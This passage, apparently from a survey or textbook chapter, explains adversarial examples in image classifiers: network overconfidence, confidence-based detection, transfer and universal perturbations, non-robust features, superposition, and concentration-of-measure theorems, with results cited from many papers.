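4. The class with the largest vₖ·x gains on every other class in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

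The proof requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is almost always true of a trained network. Two classes can then tie for the largest vₖ·x only in exceptional directions. For RBF networks, Hein and colleagues prove instead that all classes approach the same probability far from the data.

In a test with uniform random noise, the median scaling factor α at which an ordinary network reached 99.9% confidence was 1.5 on MNIST and 8.1 on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs had values above 1. With these values clipped to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

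The theorem is about distant points and does not explain small perturbations. Its conclusion holds as α grows without limit, while pixel values stop at 1, and Hein and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to images. A perturbation of 8/255 changes an image far less than multiplying its pixel values by 8. The theorem also doesn't show that the confident label is wrong, since brightening a picture of a pelican could make the classifier more confident that it shows a pelican. Distant points and adversarial examples both involve a gap between logits that keeps growing along a line. An attacker chooses a line along which the gap grows in favour of a wrong class so quickly that a very short move is enough.

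### Lower confidence in robust models

Networks trained to withstand perturbations are less confident in general. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust CIFAR-10 models have a confidence of 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, while standard models often reach 95% or more. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs and found the same tendency, even on unaltered images. When attacked with projected gradient descent, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when wrong than when right.

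Classifiers are probably confident in their wrong answers on perturbed images because ordinary training includes no such images, so the cross-entropy loss never penalises confident mistakes on them. Training on perturbed images would add that penalty. Suppose a two-class model answers correctly on 60% of its perturbed training images and gives every answer with the same confidence. Its average loss is 1.23 at 95% confidence, mostly because of the confident mistakes, and falls to its minimum of 0.67 at 60% confidence.

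A less confident model is not always better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the images to which it gives 70% confidence. A robust model that is right 85% of the time with an average confidence of 65% is underconfident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced the finding that adversarial training improves calibration on models similar to those of Grabinski and colleagues, but found that it made calibration worse across a broader set of models. Adversarial training also doesn't always remove confident mistakes. The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on perturbed digits still had an average confidence of 81.4% when it was fooled.

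### Confidence as a detector

According to *AEGIS* (2026), early detectors rejected images on which the network's confidence was low, on the assumption that perturbations lower confidence, but attacks designed with the detector in mind can keep it high.

Even a standard attack can defeat a detector that treats low confidence as a sign of attack. Researchers often score such a detector by how often a random clean image gets higher confidence than a random attacked one, so 0.5 is chance. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored 0.034, meaning the attacked image nearly always had the higher confidence, though their perturbation budget of 0.1 was about three times the usual one. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) used a budget of only 2/255, and the score was still below chance, at 0.37.

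Given a score of 0.034, a defender might do the reverse and reject images with suspiciously high confidence. This would catch an attacker who used the whole budget, but not one who stopped at whatever confidence is normal for real photographs. Ozbulak and colleagues suggest using unusually high logits as a first warning sign, which an attacker could evade in the same way.

If a detector rejects low-confidence inputs, the attacker can maximise confidence in a wrong answer directly. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) does this by maximising the highest probability among the wrong classes. Maximising cross-entropy only lowers the probability of the correct label, which doesn't always produce the most confident wrong answer. In the pelican example, lowering the pelican logit by 5.9 would give a loss of 4.2 and a speedboat probability of 72%, while raising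 the speedboat logit by the same amount would give a lower loss, 3.9, but a speedboat probability of 98%.

Stutz and colleagues set a confidence threshold that rejected at most 1% of the clean images a network classified correctly. They attacked each network with several methods, most of which maximised confidence, at an L∞ budget of 0.03. Among perturbed images that passed the threshold, the error rate was 100% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 62.7% for one trained on half clean and half perturbed images.

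They also trained a network to become less certain as a perturbation grows, giving every class the same probability at the largest perturbation allowed. Its error rate after rejection was 68.4%, slightly worse than the other network's 62.7%. Against L2 perturbations, which neither network was trained on, its error rate was 52.2%, compared with 98.4% for the other. Low confidence can therefore help expose attacks if a network is trained to lower its confidence on perturbed inputs, but many attacks still get through.

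Kalita and Singh test whether an answer survives mild changes to the image, including a small rotation, blur and JPEG compression. Their measure combines how often the label stays the same with how little the confidence changes. It scored 0.83 at separating clean from attacked images, compared with 0.37 for confidence alone. An attacker who knew about the test could evade it by also searching for stable answers, but far fewer of those attacks succeeded.

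## What the perturbation contains and why it fools other models

An attacker computes a perturbation from the parameters of one network, but it often also works on networks with a different design, and even on those trained on different images. Any account of what a perturbation contains has to explain this transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST by splitting the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained two networks, A and B, on the first half and a third, C, on the second half. A and C have two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B's hidden layers have 123 and 456 units. For each network, they searched for the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify the test digits, then ran the altered digits through the other two. The sizes below are root-mean-square changes per pixel, and the percentages are error rates.

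| Change to the test digits | Size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Computed for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
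| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered digits, so at their original size the perturbations computed for A caused few additional errors in C. This is expected because a search for the smallest change stops just past A's decision boundary, and C's boundary is probably in a slightly different place. Enlarging the same perturbations by about 60% raised C's error rate to 43%, while random noise of equal size left it below 3%.

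The choice of training images still mattered a good deal. The enlarged perturbations transferred almost completely between A and B, which were trained on the same half of the images, but caused error rates of only 22% to 50% when transferred between models trained on different halves.

### Agreement on the wrong class

Different networks also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images of digits to fool a maxout network, then gave them to a linear softmax classifier. On the digits that both misclassified, the softmax classifier's wrong class matched the maxout network's 84.6% of the time. If their errors had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, they would have matched about 11% of the time.

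That baseline is too low because some digits look alike. A badly written 4, for example, is more likely to pass for a 9 than for a 0. A better comparison from the same experiment is the radial basis function network, which is much less linear and agreed with the maxout network on 54.3% of their shared mistakes. Part of the agreement may therefore come from similarities between digits, although Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the radial basis function network also has a strong linear component.

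Restricting the comparison to shared mistakes also affects the results. Without that restriction, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong answer as the maxout network on 54.6% of the digits that fooled the maxout network. The radial basis function network did so on only 16.0%, largely because it made fewer mistakes.

Goodfellow and colleagues extend their linear account to explain the agreement. They propose that networks trained by current methods all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the training images, so the directions that fool it also stay nearly the same. They don't claim that this explains every mistake that transfers.

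Averaging several networks does not prevent these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues combined twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of inputs when the perturbations targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9% when they targeted a single member.

### One perturbation for many images

A single perturbation can also work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for one list of pixel changes, v, that alters a network's label on most photographs. Their program starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images. For each image x, if the network gives x + v the same label as x, the program uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes x + v across a decision boundary, and adds that change to v. If v then exceeds the budget, the program projects it back to within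 the budget. It repeats the pass through the images until v fools enough of them.

They computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training images with an L∞ budget of 10/255, then added it to all 50,000 validation images, which they had not used to compute it. The label changed on 93.7% of the validation images for VGG-F, an eight-layer network, 78.9% for GoogLeNet and 84.0% for the much deeper ResNet-152. These rates count changed labels, so they include some images that the network had already labelled wrongly. A perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

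Universal perturbations also transfer between networks. The one computed for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on five other networks. The lowest rate across all the network pairs Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested was 39.2%.

For a linear classifier with two classes, this would be expected, since the same pattern of signs is the worst perturbation for every image of a 3. A deep network's boundaries could face a different direction near each photograph. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on CaffeNet, a network much like AlexNet, by finding the smallest perturbation that changed its classification of each of many validation images. Each such perturbation points at right angles to the nearest boundary. Most of them lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, whereas unrelated directions would have spread evenly over all of it.

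They then tried random perturbations with an L2 norm of 2,000 on the 0-to-255 scale, about 4% of the norm of a typical photograph. Perturbations drawn from the whole space changed 10% of labels. Those drawn from the 100 most common boundary directions changed nearly 38%, on photographs that had not been used to find those directions. The optimised universal perturbation of the same size changed about 85%.

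GoogLeNet also assigned altered photographs from most classes to a handful of dominant labels, although the program did not target any particular label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space. A direction that raises one class's logit on nearly every photograph would produce this pattern.

### Features that predict the label but that people do not use

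Shared directions explain why perturbations transfer between models, but not why separately trained networks share those directions. The patterns look meaningless. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the best perturbation for turning 3s into 7s is not recognisably related to the shapes of those digits.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that the patterns carry information about the class. On their account, photographs contain faint regularities that correlate with the label, and networks learn to use them because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label. People don't use these regularities and would not recognise them. A perturbation replaces the correct class's regularities with those of another class, and it fools other models because any network trained on similar photographs learns similar regularities.

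They make this precise for two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it goes with the label on average:

average of y f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each image:

average of the lowest y f(x + δ) within the budget > 0

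A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition and clearly fails the second. Suppose a feature and the label are each always 1 or −1, and they match on 80% of images, so their product averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can flip the feature on only 10% of images, it still matches the label on at least 70%, and the worst-case average is 0.4. If the attacker can flip it on any image, the worst-case average is −1, and a classifier that relies on the feature does worse than one that ignores it.

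Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a case in which such features arise without any flaw in the training. Each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the two clouds have the same spread but are centred on μ and −μ. If the coordinates vary independently, the best classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. In an image with two coordinates, the first might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both separate the classes equally well, but the first gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 10.

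A typical member of the first class, at (1, 0.1), has a score of 1 + 1 = 2. Lowering the second coordinate by 0.2 reduces the score to 0, whereas lowering the first by the same amount reduces it only to 1.8. A classifier that ignored the second coordinate would be much harder to fool, but it would be right on about 84% of unaltered images instead of 92%. The vulnerability arises because a change of 0.2 in the second coordinate is large relative to the variation in the data but small relative to the attacker's budget.

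### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost no other features could help predict the labels. They first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a wrong label t, computed a perturbation that made the network classify the image as t, and stored the altered image with the label t. They limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, which would change each pixel value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale if spread evenly. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels.

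They then trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
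| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, wrong label always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because dogs make up 118 of the roughly 200 original classes. If the test images keep those proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would be right more than half the time.

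The last row is the most informative, although its accuracies are the lowest. In its training set, every airplane is labelled automobile, every automobile is labelled bird, and every dog is labelled frog. A network that learned from the visible objects would call a normal photograph of a dog a frog, and would be wrong on every test image. The new network instead recognised many dogs as dogs, although every training image labelled dog was a picture of a deer in which only the perturbation indicated a dog.

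The same training set can be used to check the explanation of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues computed it with ResNet-50 and trained five network designs on it. The designs that reached the highest test accuracy were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often when the designs were trained normally instead. This fits the idea that adversarial examples transfer between networks to the extent that the networks pick up the same features, though five designs are too few to say how close the relation is.

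### Training on images with the brittle features removed

Conversely, the second experiment removes the features suspected of causing vulnerability from the training images. If they are the cause, ordinary training on the altered images should produce a more robust network.

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network, one that had undergone adversarial training, to select which features to keep. They treated the outputs of its second-to-last layer as its features. For each training image x, they started from another image picked at random and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps until the robust network's features matched those of x. They stored the result with the label of x. Any features that the robust network doesn't use come from the random starting image, so they have no relation to the label.

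For comparison, they built a second set the same way, but used an ordinary network for the selection. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and attacked them with L2 perturbations on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images built with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
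| Ordinary, images built with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

A network trained without any perturbed images withstood nearly half of the attacks at the smaller budget. Ilyas and colleagues ran attacks of up to 2,500 steps on a close variant, whose training images were built from noise instead of random photographs. Its accuracy levelled off at about 48%, so the robustness does not seem to come from a weak attack.

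But the filtered images recovered only part of the robustness that adversarial training achieves. At a perturbation budget of 0.5, the network trained on them had a robust accuracy of 21.85%, compared with 70.90% for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the gap to the new network being less robust on fresh images than on its training images, and to the filtered images differing from normal ones. Their selection of features is also only approximate, because matching the robust network's features isn't guaranteed to leave everything else unchanged.

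### Objections and perturbations that carry nothing useful

The experiments prompted an exchange in the online journal *Distill*. One concern was that the perturbations might leak robust features. A perturbation towards "frog" could make an image of a dog very slightly more frog-like, in ways that a person could see if they were stronger, and a network might learn from these traces combined. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this for the set with random wrong labels and, according to Ilyas and colleagues, found that it could account for a small amount of test accuracy. Leakage is a much weaker explanation for the 43.7% accuracy, because the robust features in that set point strongly to the wrong class.

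*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, published in *Distill* with the original researchers' reply, raises the more basic objection that the second network may just be copying the first. The first network's answers served as the labels, so enough of them might let the second network reconstruct the first, whatever the images contain. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiments also work when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights and must be copying its features, as their own hypothesis holds. If those features had nothing to do with real images, the second network would not recognise real images.

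In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) replied to Ilyas and colleagues by constructing adversarial examples that come from faults in one classifier rather than properties of the data. His method looks for perturbations that fool the chosen network but don't transfer to others. When he trained a new network on these examples, as Ilyas and colleagues had done with theirs, it did not learn to classify normal images.

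Ilyas and colleagues accept the result and say it supports their view, since the perturbations that fail to transfer are also the ones from which a new network learns nothing. They had claimed that non-robust features cause adversarial examples, but not that they are the only cause. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concede that parts of the original presentation could have been clearer.

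*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, concludes that even the initially sceptical commentators failed to refute the findings and extended them instead. That is a fair assessment of the experiments, but the original paper's title claims too much, because Nakkiran's construction means that at least some adversarial examples are bugs. Stripping every useful non-robust feature from a dataset might therefore stop most transfer and still leave a network open to an attacker who knows its parameters.

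Ilyas and colleagues measure a feature's usefulness by how well it predicts labels in supervised classification, the same task that trained the network under attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) criticises this measure and proposes a stricter standard, under which a feature must also help in other kinds of learning. Someone could therefore accept all the accuracies above and still hold that the perturbations contain only shortcuts for supervised classification, not real features of the object.

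### Superposition

More recent work looks for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature, such as fur or open water, as a direction in the space of its outputs. A layer with 512 outputs can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features than that if the directions are not quite at right angles, which is called superposition.

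The price is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the strength that the network reads off for feature j is

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ·vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

The first term is the right answer and the rest are interference. In a normal photograph most features are absent, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features at once. If fifty unrelated features each overlap with "speedboat" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the reading for "speedboat". Small aligned changes to pixels add up in the same way, except that this sum is over features inside the network. On this account, the perturbation looks like noise because it contains traces of many things that have nothing to do with speedboats.

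In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) think that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks pack more features into each unit when each feature is rarer in the data, so the researchers could control the amount of superposition. Vulnerability generally increased with superposition but dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features also matters. Adversarial training lowered both the vulnerability and the number of features per unit.

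No one can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's outputs from a small number of active features, and found that it made smaller errors on robust networks than on ordinary ones. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. The evidence is indirect, though, because robust networks might simply have outputs that are easier to compress.

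They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. Projected gradient descent raised the average in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. Since that method also fools ordinary ImageNet networks easily, an attack may be able to succeed without activating many extra features in the last stage.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism where they could calculate the right answer. Each input to their small network is a piece of evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers could therefore recompute the correct label after every perturbation. The network is linear and has fewer hidden dimensions than classes. If the encoder multiplies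 the input by a matrix W and the output layer reads class k along the direction wₖ, the L2 perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

The perturbations that projected gradient descent found pointed in nearly this direction. Their cosine similarity with it was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget. The data were of the same kind, so the vulnerability came from the compression rather than from brittle regularities in the inputs.

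The same experiments show that attacks can also transfer because the data lead every network to make the same compromises in how it arranges the classes in its hidden space, even if the perturbation contains nothing that predicts the label. When the inputs varied independently, each training run produced a different arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. With an intermediate amount of correlation, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes tended to appear together, the networks all settled on almost the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred.

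Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also changes the logits of unrelated classes, for instance lowering the one for horse and raising the one for ship. The overlaps between the class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one per class.

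The strongest agreement therefore comes from severely constrained networks. The version with two dimensions classified only 58.7% of normal images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the version with ten. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have enough dimensions for ten classes, yet their robust accuracy is still zero. Overlap between class directions in the last layer therefore can't be the main reason they are vulnerable, although overlap between features in earlier layers might be.

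Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis claim more than their evidence from real networks supports. Neither paper overturns the experiments with mislabelled images, which Gorton and Lewis explain by proposing that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on normal images, so a new network can learn from them. The superposition account differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues mainly over where brittleness comes from. Ilyas and colleagues hold that a feature's robustness depends on how it appears in the data, whereas on Stevinson and colleagues' account the same feature could be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what it overlaps with.

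### What people can see in a perturbation

All these accounts assume that the perturbation means nothing to a person, which the researchers mostly judged by eye. Szegedy and colleagues' changes to ImageNet pictures had an average root-mean-square size of 0.0065, less than two 8-bit steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues allowed their universal perturbations to change each pixel value by up to ten steps, and printed examples to support calling them "quasi-imperceptible". Looking at examples can show that a change is hard to notice, but it can't rule out an influence on what people think they see, because a difference they can't point to may still sway a quick or uncertain judgement.

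Experiments on people suggest that human and machine perception differ less sharply than the examples imply. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes two such experiments. In work from 2018, Elsayed and colleagues devised a way of perturbing images that fooled networks and also fooled people who had only limited time to look. In the other experiment, people had to say which of several labels a computer was most likely to give to an adversarial image, and they did much better than chance on most of the images.

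Elsayed and colleagues' result is limited because people saw the images only briefly. An adversarial example has to keep its correct label only for someone who can look at it properly, so a mistake made at a glance doesn't show that the label has changed. The result is still evidence against the idea that perturbations act only on peculiarities of artificial networks, because human vision at a glance has some of the same weaknesses.

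People can guess a network's label for an image more easily than they can be fooled by the image themselves. Someone can see plainly that a picture shows a dog, notice a texture that looks a little like scales, and correctly guess that the network will label it "fish". Correct guesses like this mean that people can see some of what the network responds to if they look for it. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, which is probably too strong for at least some of the images that fool networks.

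## Why every image lies close to a wrong class

If a small perturbation changes how a photograph is classified, the photograph was already close to a decision boundary. Tests with random noise can make it seem far from one. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared attacks and noise on the same images. They used the gradient to look for an adversarial perturbation of each image. Where they found one, they also tried 2,000 random perturbations with L2 norms up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large, and recorded whether any caused an error.

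| | CIFAR-10, two classes at a time | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images with an adversarial perturbation | 90.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of these, fooled by noise up to 2 times as large | 0.17% | not measured | not measured |
| Fooled by noise up to 5 times as large | 2.6% | not measured | not measured |
| Fooled by noise up to 10 times as large | 40.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

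Almost every ImageNet photograph that a small perturbation could push across a boundary therefore withstood 2,000 random pushes of ten times the size.

### The conjecture of rare pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are too rare to turn up in a test set but occur near almost every image. They compared these examples to the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two numbers, yet a number picked at random from an interval has zero probability of being rational. They said they did not know how often adversarial inputs occur.

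The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true of a neural network. The network's logits change continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong class is clearly ahead for one image, it is also ahead for every image close enough to that one. Rational numbers don't fill a region in this way, because there are irrational numbers arbitrarily close to every rational.

A looser version, with many small scattered pockets, fits later findings poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues found that wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε along a straight line, whereas a small pocket would soon end. Scattered pockets also make universal perturbations hard to explain, because the same pixel changes would have to move most photographs into a pocket.

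The rarity that the pockets were meant to explain doesn't require them either. Suppose an image is at an L2 distance r from a flat boundary, with everything on the far side misclassified. Sutton and colleagues prove that if a random perturbation is drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around the image, its probability of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, random noise ten times as large as the distance to the boundary has about a one in ten million chance of crossing it. Half of the space is on the wrong side, but noise almost never reaches it because only a tiny part of a random perturbation points towards the boundary.

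The assumption of a flat boundary explains why noise rarely works, but it predicts a success rate that is far too low. If each attempt has a one in ten million chance of success, 2,000 attempts per image should fool the classifier on at most 0.02% of the images, but the measured figure was 40.6%. Real boundaries may bend towards the image in other directions. The attack also searched along only one direction for each image, so it may have missed closer boundaries.

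### Concentration of measure

A flat boundary is a special case of a more general fact about spaces with many dimensions. Suppose every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image is chosen at random between 0 and 1. The average of the 3,072 values is then close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0052, so only about 3% of such images have an average above 0.51.

The darker half of all possible images consists of those with an average pixel value of 0.5 or less. Lowering every pixel value by 0.01 brings an image with an average of 0.51 into this half, and that perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.55. About 97% of random images have an average of 0.51 or less, so they are within 0.55 of the darker half, even though two random images are typically 22.6 apart. With four times as many pixel values, the averages would vary half as much and the same change per pixel would have twice the norm, so about 97% of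 random images would still be within 0.55 of the darker half.

The same reasoning applies to any set that fills at least half of the cube of possible images, whatever its shape, and not just to the darker half. According to a bound that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, all but a fraction e^(−πr²) of the cube lies within an L2 distance r of such a set. The fraction left out is at most 4.3% for r = 1 and less than four in a million for r = 2. This is called concentration of measure. In an image of the usual ImageNet size, an L2 norm of 2 amounts to a typical change per pixel value of only 1.3 steps on the 0–255 scale.

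Such bounds come from isoperimetric inequalities, which identify the shape of a given size that grows least when a layer of fixed thickness is added all round. In the plane, that shape is a disc. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the version for normally distributed noise, where the shape is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Of all error regions that noise hits equally often, one with a single flat boundary is therefore the hardest to reach with a small perturbation.

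This ties errors in noise directly to adversarial examples. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of the versions of a photograph that have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 added to each pixel value. At least half of all the noisy versions must then lie within an L2 distance of 0.23 of an error. At the usual ImageNet size, the noise itself has an L2 norm of about 39. A network can therefore be 99% accurate under heavy noise and still have errors very close to most of the noisy images. (The result is about the noisy versions, so it doesn't directly give the distance from the original photograph.)

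### Two balls that almost coincide

Sutton and colleagues also build a model in which high accuracy, resistance to noise and vulnerability to attack occur together. Each of two classes is a cloud of points inside a ball of radius 1. In one example, the centre of each ball is 0.05 from a flat boundary halfway between the two centres, so the balls almost coincide.

If the points are spread evenly through the balls, this classifier would put almost half of them on the wrong side in three dimensions, but almost none in 150,528 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a point's position along any one direction typically differs from that of its ball's centre by only about 1/√n, or 0.0026, so nearly every point is on the correct side and about 0.05 from the boundary.

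A perturbation with a norm of 0.1 in the right direction moves nearly every point across the boundary. A random perturbation with a norm of 2.5 typically moves a point towards or away from the boundary by only 0.006, and its probability of causing an error is at most about two in ten million. The gradient points straight at the boundary, so it gives the attacker the best direction. A perturbation that moves one point far enough past the boundary also moves nearly all the other points in its class across it. Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for curved boundaries and other distributions.

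The effect depends on the margin between the points and the boundary. In another version of the model, the typical margin shrinks towards zero as n grows, and random noise then causes errors with a probability that does not vanish. If a small margin is still much wider than the distance that noise moves a point in any one direction, random noise rarely reveals the vulnerability.

The model explains how the two facts can both be true, but its classes are almost identical. If the points are spread evenly, moving the whole first ball by 0.1 turns it into the second ball. A perturbed point is then an ordinary member of the other class, and no classifier could tell that it started in the first. Real images differ from this model because a perturbed photo of a pelican still looks like a pelican.

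### Two spheres with a clear gap

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues place two classes on separate concentric spheres, so the classes never overlap. In the version that *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) describes, the radii are 1 and 1.3. A classifier that checks whether a point is more than 1.15 from the centre makes no errors and withstands every perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.15.

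Neural networks trained on this task reached very low error rates, but most randomly chosen points were still close to an error. Gilmer and colleagues attribute this to the high dimension combined with a small but non-zero error rate. Among error regions of equal size on a sphere, a round cap expands most slowly, so it sets the limit on how far typical points can be from an error. If a network in 3,072 dimensions misclassifies one point in a million on the inner sphere, at least half of the points there must be within about 0.09 of an error. Raising that distance to 0.15 would require an error rate below roughly one in 10¹⁶, too low for any test set to verify.

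The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, so it doesn't show that vulnerability is inherent in the task. *Adversarial Spheres* gives a reason to expect an imperfect network to be vulnerable, but doesn't explain why the network fails to learn a rule as simple as measuring the distance from the centre.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that another method can learn a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart and points on different spheres about 1.64. Linking every pair separated by at most slightly more than 1.41 therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer ones isolated. A method that copies the label of the nearest example fails, because the example nearest to an outer point is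 usually an inner one, about 1.64 away instead of 1.84.

### Theorems about every classifier

Shafahi and colleagues prove a result that applies even to a classifier without errors. It assumes that the images of a class are spread over the cube with a density that never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 means that they are spread evenly over the whole cube. The classifier can be anything that divides the cube into regions, as long as it assigns less than half of the volume to the class in question. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate it, after correcting a misprint, a random image of the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label, with a probability of at least

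1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. Even if the class is confined to a ten-billionth of the cube, so that U is 10¹⁰, a distance of 2.8 is enough for about 99% of its images. Spread evenly over an image of the usual ImageNet size, that distance changes each pixel value by less than two 8-bit steps. The guarantee is much weaker for L∞ budgets and becomes vacuous as n grows.

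Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extend the theorem to targeted attacks. If the region for the target class fills at least a fraction V of the cube, the distance to it exceeds the untargeted distance by at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). For a class that fills a thousandth of the cube, the extra L2 distance is at most about 1.5, however many pixels there are. Larger images spread this distance over more pixel values, so the extra change to each value needed to choose the wrong label becomes negligible. In their experiments, targeted attacks needed larger perturbations than untargeted ones, but the gap was modest and narrowed as images got larger.

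A theorem about every classifier also applies to people, because they sort images into classes too. If its assumptions held for photographs, almost every picture of a pelican would be within two 8-bit steps of one that people see as something else. Salvatore and colleagues point out that neural networks are far less robust than human vision, or at least that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. Human vision is therefore a counterexample to the claim that high dimension makes every classifier of photographs fragile, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must be false for photographs.

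### Real classes fill almost none of the cube

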